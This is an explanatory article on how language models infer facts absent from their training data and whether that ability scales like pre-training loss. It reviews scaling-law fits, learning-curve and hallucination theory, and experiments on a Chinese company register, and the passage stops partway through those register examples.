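# How language models infer facts they were not trained on, and whether this scales like pre-training loss

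## Unseen facts and pre-training scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one small piece at a time, and in the process it absorbs many facts from its training text. It sometimes also gives the right answer about a fact that the text never contained, because other facts make that answer likely. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* that the more facts a model trains on, the better it predicts the ones left out, following a power law that resembles the laws for language-model training in general. If the resemblance is real, developers could use small experiments to forecast what a large model will infer, including material they removed on purpose. The claim is hard to assess because researchers use "unseen" to mean several different things, and two scaling laws can resemble each other in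 more than one way.

### From next-token prediction to single facts

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token before the adjustment. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero. Test loss is the average loss over text not used in training. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, on a large and general body of text.

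Researchers count parameters differently. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) leaves out embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into vectors, because the trends were much cleaner without them. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) includes embedding parameters. The difference is small for large models, but it can matter for models with a few tens of millions of parameters, which much of the work on facts uses.

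An epoch is one pass through the training data. General pre-training mostly stays near a single epoch. In Hoffmann and colleagues' data mixture, for example, 1.4 trillion training tokens amounted to 0.75 epochs of the books and 3.4 of Wikipedia. Models need far more repetition to memorise isolated facts. Lu and colleagues' models, which had 20 million to 500 million parameters, could memorise almost nothing accurately in fewer than 35 epochs, and their capacity did not level off until about 1,000. So comparing a scaling curve for facts with one for pre-training usually also means comparing many epochs with about one.

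Lu and colleagues wrote each fact as a fact triple of entity, attribute and value, such as (SpaceX, CEO, Elon Musk), so that they could study facts one by one. A fixed template turns the entity and attribute into a short prompt, and the model learns to produce the value. Most of the triples come from a register of ten million companies with 22 fields each. The model has memorised a triple if it trained on that triple and gives exactly the right value. An unseen fact is a true triple that the researchers kept out of training and used only for testing. The format also avoids a problem with ordinary test loss, which averages over every token in a text, including many that have nothing to do with facts.

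### Four ways for a fact to be unseen

A model can sometimes infer facts about an entity it has never seen from the entity's name. For example, the company register gives the legal type of Tiktok Co., Ltd. as "Co., Ltd.", which the model can copy from the name. If a firm's name included a town, the model could also narrow down the firm's longitude. But there is little in a name to indicate the founding date, so even within one table, some attributes of a new company can be guessed and others are nearly impossible to guess.

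In other experiments, the model has seen the entities in training but not the link between them. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) gives the example of Mary, a writer who, according to the training text, grew up in France, went to French schools and writes her books in French. The text never mentions her native language. The clues to it are in the other facts the model has learned about Mary, and her name need not provide any.

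A fact can also be unseen because the training data contained the facts needed to derive it but not the fact itself. For example, the gap between two companies' longitudes follows by subtraction, and knowing a company's legal representative is enough to answer which company that person represents. A question that requires chaining two or more facts is called a multi-hop question. A model could in principle answer all of these from what it was trained on. But when Lu and colleagues trained models on facts together with their reversals, or with the gaps derived from them, the models memorised the redundant facts about as poorly as the same number of unrelated ones, so the overlap saved no capacity.

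In the mildest case, a fact is withheld from training in one form while related text remains. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, did this with a method they call target thinning. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on web text that still named the capitals of countries, but the training program ignored the model's predictions wherever the next token was a capital. In those places the model was never trained to predict "Paris", for example, but it still used "Paris" as context for the words that followed. Marosi and Antal compared models with the same background loss, which is the test loss on everything except the withheld targets. Such models have made the same general progress, so any remaining difference on capitals comes from the withholding.

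Success in one of these settings is weak evidence about the others. A model can infer a company's legal form from its name using one shallow rule that holds across millions of rows. To reverse a fact, the model must retrieve that particular fact in the opposite direction, and data about other companies doesn't enable it to do so, however much there is.

The settings also differ in how strong the inference is. Mary is a case of statistical generalisation. The conclusion is probable, and each further detail about her makes it more probable, but some people with exactly her biography grew up speaking another language at home. With entailment, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If John lives in Tokyo, Tokyo is in Japan and people in Japan speak Japanese, then people speak Japanese where John lives. A good enough model could therefore in principle reduce its loss on entailed facts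 to zero, but even an ideal reasoner would have some loss on facts like Mary's native language, because the evidence does not settle the answer. It would also be wrong about the exceptions, and critics would call those errors hallucinations. Mehri and Schütze suspect that the usual assumption that a model should assert nothing beyond what its training text states or implies is misguided for this reason.

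A model that has learned "the CEO of SpaceX is Elon Musk" and then completes "the company that Elon Musk runs as CEO is" is handling new wording for a fact it had already learned. This tests its command of language, or at most its recall from a new direction, so strict paraphrase (same fact, same direction, different words) does not count as inferring an unseen fact. Lu and colleagues deliberately exclude paraphrase by using the same template in training and testing. Excluding it is harder in experiments on natural text, because a filter that removes one statement of a fact but misses a reworded one leaves the fact in the training data. The model's later success then looks like inference.

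### The laws of 2020 and 2022

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates loss to model size, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When data was plentiful and only the number of parameters N held the model back, the test loss followed

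L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

and when a large model had only D tokens to learn from, it followed

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095.

Each is a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the exponent sets the line's steepness. With an exponent of 0.076, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. For the data law, the researchers trained a large model of fixed shape on data subsets of different sizes and ended each run when its test loss stopped falling. Neither formula includes a loss floor, the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes. Kaplan and colleagues knew that a floor must exist, since nobody can predict natural language perfectly, but they saw no sign of the curves flattening within the range they tested.

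Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and put size and data into a single formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. People often call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that the same team built with its help. E stands for the entropy of natural text, the loss of an ideal predictor. The term in N is the penalty for having a finite model, even a perfectly trained one, and the term in D is the penalty for stopping after a finite amount of data.

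Hoffmann's exponents look three or four times as large as Kaplan's, but much of the gap comes from the formulas. Kaplan's exponents describe how fast the whole loss falls, while Hoffmann's describe how fast one part of it falls after the floor and the other part are subtracted. Because that part is small, the total falls only gently even when the part falls steeply.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of Hoffmann's runs from the coloured dots in a published plot and refitted the formula, getting α = 0.348, β = 0.366 and E = 1.82. The original fit was wrong because the optimiser stopped too early, as the original team confirmed, and rounding in the published exponents added to the error. With the corrected values, raising the training data of a one-billion-parameter model from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens cuts the data term from 0.46 to 0.20 nats,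 a fall of 57%. The floor stays at 1.82 and the size term at 0.36, so the total loss falls by only 10%, from 2.63 to 2.37. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the true next token rises from about 7% to about 9%. Another tenfold increase, to a trillion tokens, would cut the loss by only 0.11 nats more. Under Kaplan's data law, by contrast, every tenfold increase in data cuts the whole loss by 20%, with no floor, provided the model is large enough to make use of the data.

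Repeating the calculation with Hoffmann's unrounded values, including a data exponent of 0.285, gives totals within 0.02 nats of the two above. Two data exponents that differ by more than 25%, each with its own floor and coefficients, therefore predict nearly the same losses at these scales. Anyone who wants to show that facts scale with "the" pre-training exponent has to account for this uncertainty about its value.

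### Fits from 2026

The two laws are now historical reference points. Newer work mostly uses Hoffmann's formula as the standard of comparison, and much of it is about where that formula fails.

In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula, which adds a size term and a data term to a floor, to two large grids of runs. The exponents for size and data were 0.27 and 0.24 on Farseer, a published grid of 404 runs, and 0.34 and 0.31 on 134 runs of their own. They also showed that the effects of size and data depend on each other, which a plain sum does not capture. Increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum predicts, and the sum is off by several percent when a model is very large or very small for its data. They therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a power k before adding the floor. The fitted values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45, and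 prediction errors beyond the fitted range typically shrank by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The other fitted values also changed a great deal, and on the Farseer runs the floor fell from 0.45 to 0.03. They do not conclude that there is no floor, because none of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off. The total loss can be estimated from these runs, but not how much of it is permanent.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that general mechanisms fix the exponents at one third, for data and also for model size when the ratio of width to depth is optimal, so that only the coefficients vary with the text and the architecture. They report good agreement with Hoffmann's runs and with the Farseer grid, where a fit that left the exponents free gave 0.27 and 0.24. Both descriptions fit the points tolerably well, which is a reason to doubt that either result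 determines the exponent, though one third is at least in the right range.

Two further studies quantify this doubt. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) held out a fifth of Hoffmann's reconstructed runs and found that general-purpose regression methods predicted them better than the joint formula did. Letting the data exponent vary with model size also described the runs more accurately. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for parameter settings that fit four published sets of runs at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, the most extreme of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much compute they predicted a given loss would require. Part of that spread reflects imperfect fitting procedures, but on synthetic data, fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor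 of 75.

The same formula also fits models of non-language data, but the exponents are very different from those for text. *Predict before you train* (2026) applied it to models of particle-physics data and found exponents of 0.225 for model size and 0.059 for data. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) found 0.81 and 0.57, respectively, for single-cell biology data.

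| Fit | Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent | Floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, separate laws | Web text | 0.076 | 0.095 | none |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Mixed text and code | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, Hoffmann's runs | Mixed text and code | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.82 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | Language-model pre-training data | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
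| Videau and colleagues, own runs | Language-model pre-training data | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1.75 |
| *Predict before you train* | Particle physics | 0.225 | 0.059 | below about 0.2 |
| *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* | Single cells | 0.81 | 0.57 | 2.90 |

The exponents in Kaplan's row are not directly comparable with those in the other rows, because that row describes the whole loss and the others describe parts of it. The floors also depend on how a dataset is tokenized.

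Even within language, the exponents vary more when the loss is measured on particular answers instead of running text. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted Hoffmann's formula separately to the loss on the correct answers of nine question sets. For Natural Questions, the size and data exponents were 0.36 and 0.35, similar to ordinary pre-training values. For SimpleQA, another set of open-domain questions, they were 0.23 and 0.96. These fits are rough. When the researchers left out one model size and predicted its loss from the others, the average error was 17% on Natural Questions and 21% on SimpleQA.

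### Text unlike the training text

An older result makes it plausible that performance on unseen facts could scale as pre-training loss does. Kaplan and colleagues trained models only on their web collection, then measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web. On each of these, the loss fell as a power law in model size, with almost the same exponent as on the training distribution. It was higher than the loss on the training distribution by a roughly constant amount, which grew only very slowly. A model's loss on the other texts depended almost entirely on its loss on the training distribution, and hardly at all on how long it had trained or how close it was to convergence.

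This striking regularity does not establish the claim about facts, for two reasons. First, text from another source differs from the training text in style and subject but shares its grammar, common phrases and many of its facts, so an average over all tokens could improve steadily even if the few tokens that state a new fact improved late or never. Second, the parallel lines are plotted against model size, whereas the power law of Lu and colleagues is a function of the number of training facts.

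### What "similar scaling" could mean

The claim that a model's ability to infer unseen facts scales like pre-training loss could mean any of the following, and evidence for one does not establish the next.

1. The same functional form. The loss on unseen facts traces a straight line on logarithmic axes, perhaps after subtraction of a floor. This is a weak test. Models of particle collisions and of cells pass it too, and over a short range of data sizes many curves that are not power laws would pass as well.

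2. Similar exponents. The comparison has to use one formula on both sides. A data exponent of 0.3 would sit comfortably among the language fits if it came from Hoffmann's formula, and would be three times too steep if it came from a fit of Kaplan's kind, without a floor. It also needs error bars, given how far equally good fits can diverge.

3. A floor. Leaving it out can do real damage to a forecast. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a power law without a floor to the five smallest models of the public Pythia series, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and the law put the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model 0.50 nats too low. With a floor, the average prediction error on a held-out test fell from 22% to 6% for one version of the training data and to 10% for the other. For facts the floor has a direct meaning, namely the uncertainty that remains when a model has extracted every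 clue, and it should be high for founding dates and low for legal forms.

4. Smooth improvement with model size as well as with data. Pre-training loss falls along both axes, and the two interact. A law in the number of facts, measured on one model, leaves open whether a larger model would infer more from the same facts or would simply memorise them better.

5. A predictable link from loss to accuracy. Suppose a model raises the probability of the right value from 0.2 to 0.4 while a wrong value holds steady at 0.5. The loss falls from 1.61 to 0.92 nats and the model's top answer is as wrong as before. Singh and colleagues met a version of this when they gave models relevant passages to draw on at question time. Small models gained more in the probability of the correct answer, while on multiple-choice questions large models gained more in accuracy.

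## What theory predicts for the loss on unseen facts

For unseen facts, the loss floor is the entropy of the value given everything the model has learned. Only the excess over this floor can shrink as the training set grows.

### Floors and apparent exponents

Suppose a government gives every company a random eight-digit registration number. For a new company, all 100 million numbers are equally likely, so the lowest average loss a model can reach is ln(10^8), or 18.4 nats. Training on a few thousand companies is enough for a model to learn that the answer has eight digits, which brings its loss down to about 18.4 nats. Training on ten million more will not reduce the loss further.

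For a district code, by contrast, the loss can keep falling for a long time. If a company's name contains its town, and the town has three districts with equally many companies, the floor on the loss is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. To reach it, the model has to learn which codes go with which towns, which it can do from other companies.

The floor depends on both the attribute and the available clues. If the training data also gave the company's street address, the floor for its district code would drop to nearly zero. So the same attribute can have different floors in an experiment that withholds whole companies and one that withholds single fields.

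A floor also distorts the exponent that a researcher measures. Let the loss be L = E + B/D^b, where D is the number of training facts and E is the floor. On logarithmic axes the slope of this curve at any point has size

b(L − E)/L,

because only the second term changes with D, and it makes up a share (L − E)/L of the total. With L = 2, E = 1 and b = 0.3, a pure power law fitted near that point has an apparent exponent of 0.15, half the true one. The fit can look excellent over a short range and still give bad forecasts:

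| Training facts, relative to the fitted point | True loss (nats) | Forecast of the pure power law (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 0.71 |

By the last row the forecast is below the floor, which is impossible.

Apparent exponents are therefore hard to compare. Three attributes with b = 0.3 and a current loss of 2 nats would have apparent exponents of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.03 if their floors were 0, 1 and 1.8 nats, although the excess shrinks at the same rate in each case. Matching exponents can also mislead, because an excess that falls with Hoffmann's data exponent of 0.28 would have an apparent exponent of 0.095, the same as Kaplan's, when the floor makes up about two-thirds of the loss.

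The floor argument assumes very little and is easy to test. The loss curve for random numbers should flatten at a height we can calculate in advance. For attributes with partial clues, the loss curve should gradually become less steep on logarithmic axes.

### A power law from rare patterns

None of this explains why the excess should follow a power law in the first place. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest model that could produce one with any exponent. Each example in it is a single feature, such as a word, that completely determines the right label. The learner keeps a table of the features it has met and their labels, so it is right about every feature in the table and wrong about every new one. If feature k has probability p_k, the expected error after D examples is the sum over all k of

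p_k (1 − p_k)^D,

which is the chance that the next feature is k multiplied by the chance that none of the D examples was k.

Now let the probabilities follow a power law themselves, with p_k proportional to k^-(1+a), where k is the feature's rank from most to least common. Word frequencies in text are roughly like this. After D examples the learner has met most features with a probability above 1/D and few of those below it. The boundary lies at a rank of about D^(1/(1+a)). The total probability of all features beyond rank K is proportional to K^-a, so the error falls as

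D^(-a/(1+a)).

For facts, a "feature" could be a pattern such as the link between a town's name and a district code. If a model can use a pattern after being trained on one company that shows it, the chance that a test fact needs an unseen pattern falls with more data by the same formula. With a = 0.5, the exponent is 1/3, and a hundredfold increase in data cuts that chance about 4.6 times. For scholarly topics, whose measured frequency exponent is about 1.23, the exponent in the formula would be 0.19. If the model needed ten examples of each pattern instead of one, the curve would shift but its exponent would stay the same.

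Hutter's learner only memorises, and Hutter did not apply the model to facts. But a memorised pattern also covers companies the learner has never seen, so memorising patterns is a way to infer facts. The model also allows for exceptions, as noise in the labels. The loss is then the sum of the inherent entropy, a term from estimating probabilities that falls as 1/D for most common losses, and the earlier power law. For any finite a, the power law falls more slowly than 1/D, so at large D the loss takes the familiar form E + B/D^b.

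Other distributions of pattern frequency give different curves. If there are finitely many patterns and all are equally common, the error falls exponentially. If the probabilities fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D, much faster than in real scaling laws. Even with Zipf-like data, the power law ends when the rare patterns run out. Hutter saw this in a text of 20,469 words, where the error eventually fell faster than the fitted line. A register with a few thousand district codes should show the same thing, given enough companies. The clearest test would be to change only how common the patterns are and see whether the exponent changes as the formula predicts.

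Hutter's result also depends on each pattern being learnable separately. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts this with data built from layers of hidden rules. For such data, the learning curve is S-shaped. The error stays high until the training set reaches a size that grows exponentially with the number of layers, and then it drops. An attribute that depended on several nested rules could therefore look impossible to infer in a small experiment but be easy to infer in a large one.

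Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, studied a linear model with fixed random features, trained on fresh examples in small noisy steps. They showed that power-law data are neither sufficient nor necessary for a power-law learning curve. The model learns slowly along directions in which the data vary little. The error from not having learned the target yet follows a power law exactly when the amount of the target in directions with variation below a threshold scales as a power of that threshold.

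In one of their examples, the strengths of the directions follow an exact power law, but almost none of the target lies in the weak directions, and this part of the error falls faster than any power law. In another, the strengths fall exponentially, but the error still follows a power law. Zipf-like frequencies in the training data are therefore not enough to guarantee a power law for the loss on unseen facts. If a few common patterns determine most district codes, the loss could fall quickly even with a long tail of rare patterns.

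Wang and colleagues simulated a version of the example with almost no target in the weak directions. The loss fell quickly at first, then followed a power law with an exponent of 3/4. Noise from training on small batches caused this second stage. A straight line on logarithmic axes can therefore be a product of the training procedure, and a different schedule of learning rates and batch sizes can change its slope. Their theory covers models that see each example once, whereas experiments on facts often repeat the data hundreds of times, so its exponents may not apply to those experiments.

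### Why larger models should infer more

Hutter's learner has unlimited memory, so the theory does not include model size. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied limited memory in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. Their toy model learns a mixture of regression tasks (predicting numbers from other numbers) that all share one layer of limited width. Each task has a frequency and features of different strengths. The best layer of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength.

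This ranking can keep a layer from learning rare tasks. Suppose there are 32 tasks, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and that feature strengths within each task fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The strongest feature of the rarest task then ranks below 43 features of more common tasks, including five from the most common task. A layer of width 40 will learn fine details of common tasks and nothing about the rarest one, even with unlimited data.

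Training makes the problem worse through interference, where updates for one task overwrite what the model learned from another. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then returned it in a concentrated batch to keep its overall frequency the same. Narrow models learned some of the task from each batch but forgot it before the next, while wide models retained more and built on it. Once a wide model has learned the common tasks well, they produce only weak updates, which don't overwrite what it learned about the rare task.

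The researchers then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text plus invented tasks whose frequency they controlled. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and their gradients interfered less. This makes it more plausible that the mechanism works outside the toy model, which is linear and assumes that tasks share no features. However, the invented tasks were not facts about entities.

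In *Spectral Reach*, Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) found a compatible result with a different method. They measured whether a network's progress at each moment of training comes from strong or weak directions in its response to the data. Progress came increasingly from weak directions as training went on, and larger models reached further into them. The measurements used simple children's-style stories and small images, and they are stronger evidence that size and reach are correlated than that either causes the other.

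If these accounts are right, a larger model's advantage on unseen facts should be greatest for facts that depend on rare or complicated regularities. It should be small where one common rule is enough, as with legal forms, and absent for random registration numbers. An average over all attributes would hide these differences.

### Facts without a pattern

Theories of hallucination start from facts that no pattern can predict. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calls these arbitrary facts and gives the example of who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. Its result applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match the real frequencies of statements. If 20% of the facts in future text will be new to a calibrated model, then about 20% of its output will be statements it has not seen. The model cannot distinguish the true statements from the false ones, which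 are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

Nobody can observe directly how much of future text will be new, but an old statistical estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a good approximation: the share of the training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Kalai and Vempala use it to show that the hallucination rate is, with high probability, at least

(share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − (small correction terms).

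Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended this to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". Birthdays have 364 wrong answers each. With 100 million training examples, 20% of them seen once, a perfectly calibrated model must err on birthdays at least 18% of the time after the corrections. With a million examples, the lower bound is only about 8%. They also prove the bound is nearly tight, since some calibrated learner errs at most about 20% of the time.

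The expected proportion of facts still unseen is given by the same sum as Hutter's error. A model can reuse a pattern it learned from one company on the next, but it can't use one person's birthday to predict another's. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year and researchers leave one out of training, the loss on it stays at ln 365, or 5.90 nats, however many others the model learns. But if they draw test facts from the same source as the training data, more of the test facts will appear in training as the training set grows. The average loss will then fall, possibly as a power law, without any inference. Experiments on unseen facts have to rule this out by removing every copy of the test facts from the training data.

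The bounds depend on a strong assumption, which in the simplest version is that every statement absent from the training data is equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala relax this somewhat, but they note that the relaxed bound becomes useless if many people are "predictable eaters", who have the same lunch in the same place every day, because a model could learn those habits and hallucinate less. *Innovation* (2026) adds that, without a further assumption about how often each unseen fact will come up, the bound is vacuous once the training set exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements divided by the number of true ones.

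So the theory sets no limit on the inference of predictable facts. Kalai and colleagues derive their bound from a more general one that does cover these facts. Under the general bound, a calibrated model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid, in a test that is half valid statements and half random errors. This bound is lower where a pattern lets the model judge well. Errors are also avoidable in principle, because a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. But such a system is not calibrated, and ordinary pre-training pushes models towards calibration.

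For arbitrary facts, the error rate of a well-calibrated pre-trained model should track the share of facts that appear once in its training data, regardless of architecture. If a calibrated model's error rate on an attribute is clearly lower than that share, the attribute must follow some pattern.

### How training fills in missing facts

The theories so far describe which facts a model could infer, but not why training by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, would find the inference. The model could instead memorise the training facts and give no sensible answers about others. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains this using a very small transformer, the type of network that most language models use. Its training data gives both a city and a language for some people but only a city for others, and the test is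 whether the model can supply the missing languages.

The network has a single attention layer, the component that carries information from one token to another. Information passes through two weight matrices in sequence. Theorists often simplify this by multiplying the two into one matrix, which can do exactly the same computations. The training data had 20 city-language pairs, each with one complete example and three people whose language was missing. Both versions learned the training facts perfectly, but only the version with two separate matrices got the missing languages right.

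The reason is an implicit bias: among the many solutions that fit the training data, gradient descent favours some over others. With a combined matrix it favours a small Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. With two factors it favours a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is low when rows resemble one another. A tiny example, simpler than the one in the proof, shows the effect:

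| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | ? |

The Frobenius norm is 1.73 with a 0 in the empty cell and 2 with a 1, so the combined version predicts no language for Raul. The nuclear norm is 2.24 with a 0 and 2 with a 1, which is the lowest possible value, so the version with two factors predicts that Raul speaks French.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues prove that the right language beats every alternative by a margin of at least √(m_train/m_test) or 1, whichever is smaller, where the margin required on the training facts is 1. For each city, m_train is the number of people with both facts and m_test is the number with only the city. The bound depends only on the ratio of the two, so one person with both facts for every four with only the city gives 0.5, whatever the totals. Even one person with both facts gives a positive margin, which supports the assumption, in the illustration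 of Hutter's model, that a pattern becomes usable almost as soon as it appears.

The mathematics applies whether or not the link makes sense. If everyone in Paris in the training data also programs in Java, the network will predict that Raul, who lives in Paris, does too. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned five language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, training them further on small sets of new facts. Each set had five pairings, either real ones between cities and languages or invented ones, such as professions with colours. The researchers then measured how highly each model ranked the right answer among ten candidates, with 0 as the best rank.

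The average rank was between 0 and 0.13 on real pairings and between 0.15 and 4.55 on invented ones. A model that knew only the right category and guessed among its five members would average 2, and 17 of the 20 scores for invented pairings were better than that, several only narrowly. For three of the five models, the hardest invented pairing was the one that matched cities with the wrong languages, which contradicted what the models already knew. The models learned spurious links, but less reliably than true ones, and earlier knowledge seems to explain part of the gap.

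The proof covers only one layer and, in the version with two factors, takes the attention pattern as given. It also assumes a rule without exceptions, so the loss has no floor. It can explain why a model infers that Raul speaks French, but not how the model would arrive at a calibrated probability of 80%. A direct test would vary the ratio of complete to incomplete examples separately from their total number. The theory predicts that the ratio matters more.

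### Related entities stored close together

The same tendency may show up in how larger networks arrange what they store. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) argue that models often build a geometric memory, in which training moves the entities' vectors until entities that are linked, directly or through others, lie close together. This differs from the usual picture of associative memory, in which each entity has an arbitrary vector and a matrix records which pairs of entities belong together.

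The paper's main test uses a graph in which many separate paths of equal length start at one central node. The model memorises every link in the graph, in both directions, and also practises finding the route from the centre to the end of 75% of the paths. For the remaining paths, it has to name the first node after the centre when given only the last node. If the model stored the links as a lookup table, it would have to trace back up to ten links without writing anything down, which should be extremely hard to learn. Yet the models reached accuracies of up to 100%, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. They can do this because their vectors for nodes on the same path lie close together, so a model only has to pick the neighbour of the centre that is nearest to the end node.

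The geometry appears even when the model trains only on single links and never on finding routes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested and rejected several obvious explanations. Limited capacity did not explain it, because the networks were large enough to hold a lookup table. The geometry was not easier to learn either, since in small graphs it took about a hundred training steps to form and a lookup table took about two. For sparse graphs, it is also not much more compact than a lookup table. In a simpler two-layer network, they traced the geometry to a bias toward the graph's leading eigenvectors, which describe its large-scale structure. Why deeper networks share this bias is an open question.

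The facts these models infer follow from the links they memorised, but the links themselves are arbitrary and cannot be guessed from one another. Geometric memory should therefore help with facts that require chaining, and with missing links in graphs where neighbours tend to share links. It should not help with random links, so the lowest achievable loss on those stays the same. It may also make models assert links between unlinked entities whose representations are close. The theory does not predict how large a model a particular graph needs. Other researchers estimate this using measures of the graph's complexity, such as graph search entropy.

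*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can store R random attributes for each of N subjects using vectors whose length grows only as R log N. Each subject's vector is a sum of parts, one per attribute, and a small network picks out the part needed to answer the question. In experiments with 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, vectors of length 128 were enough when they were trained, compared with 512 when they stayed random. The total number of parameters is about the same as for a lookup table, but most of them are in the embedding table. A scaling law that counts only non-embedding parameters, as Kaplan's does, would miss much of this storage.

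They also proved that chaining random facts in one go requires a large model. To answer a k-hop question this way, their constructions need either a network as wide as the total number of facts or vectors whose length grows as R^k, and a lower bound shows that this is close to the best possible. If the model writes out the intermediate answers, the required size hardly rises with k. The ten-hop success on the path graph is consistent with this result because one cluster per path summarises the whole chain, whereas random facts have no such summary. Implicit reasoning should therefore depend heavily on how regular the facts are, and the number of hops alone will not predict it.

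Real language models show some sign of this structure. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted simple linear maps from a model's internal vector for an entity to the entity's attribute, then tested them on other entities. On facts that the models knew, the maps picked the right first token out of the whole vocabulary 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. This is a correlation, so it does not establish that the models use the structure to infer anything.

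The theory makes more specific predictions about mistakes. In experiments with vectors too short to hold all the facts, 78% to 84% of the errors were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation, such as a person's birthplace instead of their employer. Models with random vectors made this kind of error much less often at similar accuracy. If large language models store facts in the same way, many of their wrong answers should be correct for a different relation of the same subject, or for a close neighbour of that subject.

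## The power law measured on a company register

Lu and colleagues' paper is mostly about memorisation. Their evidence on unseen facts comes from a few experiments in which they trained models on a table of Chinese companies and tested them on companies held out of training. The details of that table explain what the models could infer and raise most of the doubts about the power law.

### The table and the models

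INTSIG, a commercial data company, supplied the table. One of its 22 fields is the company's name, which leaves 21 attributes to predict. Three of these are identification numbers and three are dates. Four are coordinates, since longitude and latitude each appear twice, once from the map service Amap. Seven are categories: the company's type, its status, its legal representative's title, a code for each of those three, and the representative's type, such as "individual". The other four are the representative's name, the registered capital, the registration authority and the district code.

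Lu and colleagues wrote one template per attribute. Each template contains nothing about the company except its name, so the name is the only clue to an unseen company's attributes.

The models follow the design of Qwen-1.5, a family of Chinese language models. Most of their parameters are in the embedding tables. The model with 44 million parameters produced most of the results on unseen facts. It has six layers, with 5.1 million parameters outside the embedding tables. Except in one comparison, the models started from random parameters, so everything they had learned about Chinese towns or businesses came from the register. Lu and colleagues chose the learning rate for each model size to maximise memorisation in short runs. Choosing it for performance on unseen facts might have changed the results on those facts.

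### What a company's name gives away

Lu and colleagues published 14 test cases for three attributes. These six are typical:

| Attribute | Unseen company | Model's answer | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude | Zhangjiajie Jiahao Construction Engineering Co., Ltd. | 110.4939900034971 | 110.4939900034971 |
| Longitude | Zhangjiajie Changtu Construction Co., Ltd. | 110.4939900034971 | 110.490945197 |
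| Registered capital | Yongzhou City Handsome Sister Fruit Shop | ¥10^4 | ¥10^4 |
| Registered capital | Yueyang City Chenghong Fruit Shop | ¥10^4 | ¥10^5 |
| Company type | Hunan Zhongtie Travel Agency Co., Ltd. Lusong Branch | LLC Branch | LLC Branch |
| Company type | Xiangcheng Hotel, Taoyuan County | Sole Proprietorship | Sole Proprietorship |

The training data included an agricultural firm in Zhangjiajie, a city in Hunan province, at longitude 110.4939900034971. The model gave exactly this longitude for three unseen firms with Zhangjiajie in their names, and it was right about one. The other two answers were off by about 300 metres and 1.2 kilometres, but only an exact match counts as correct.

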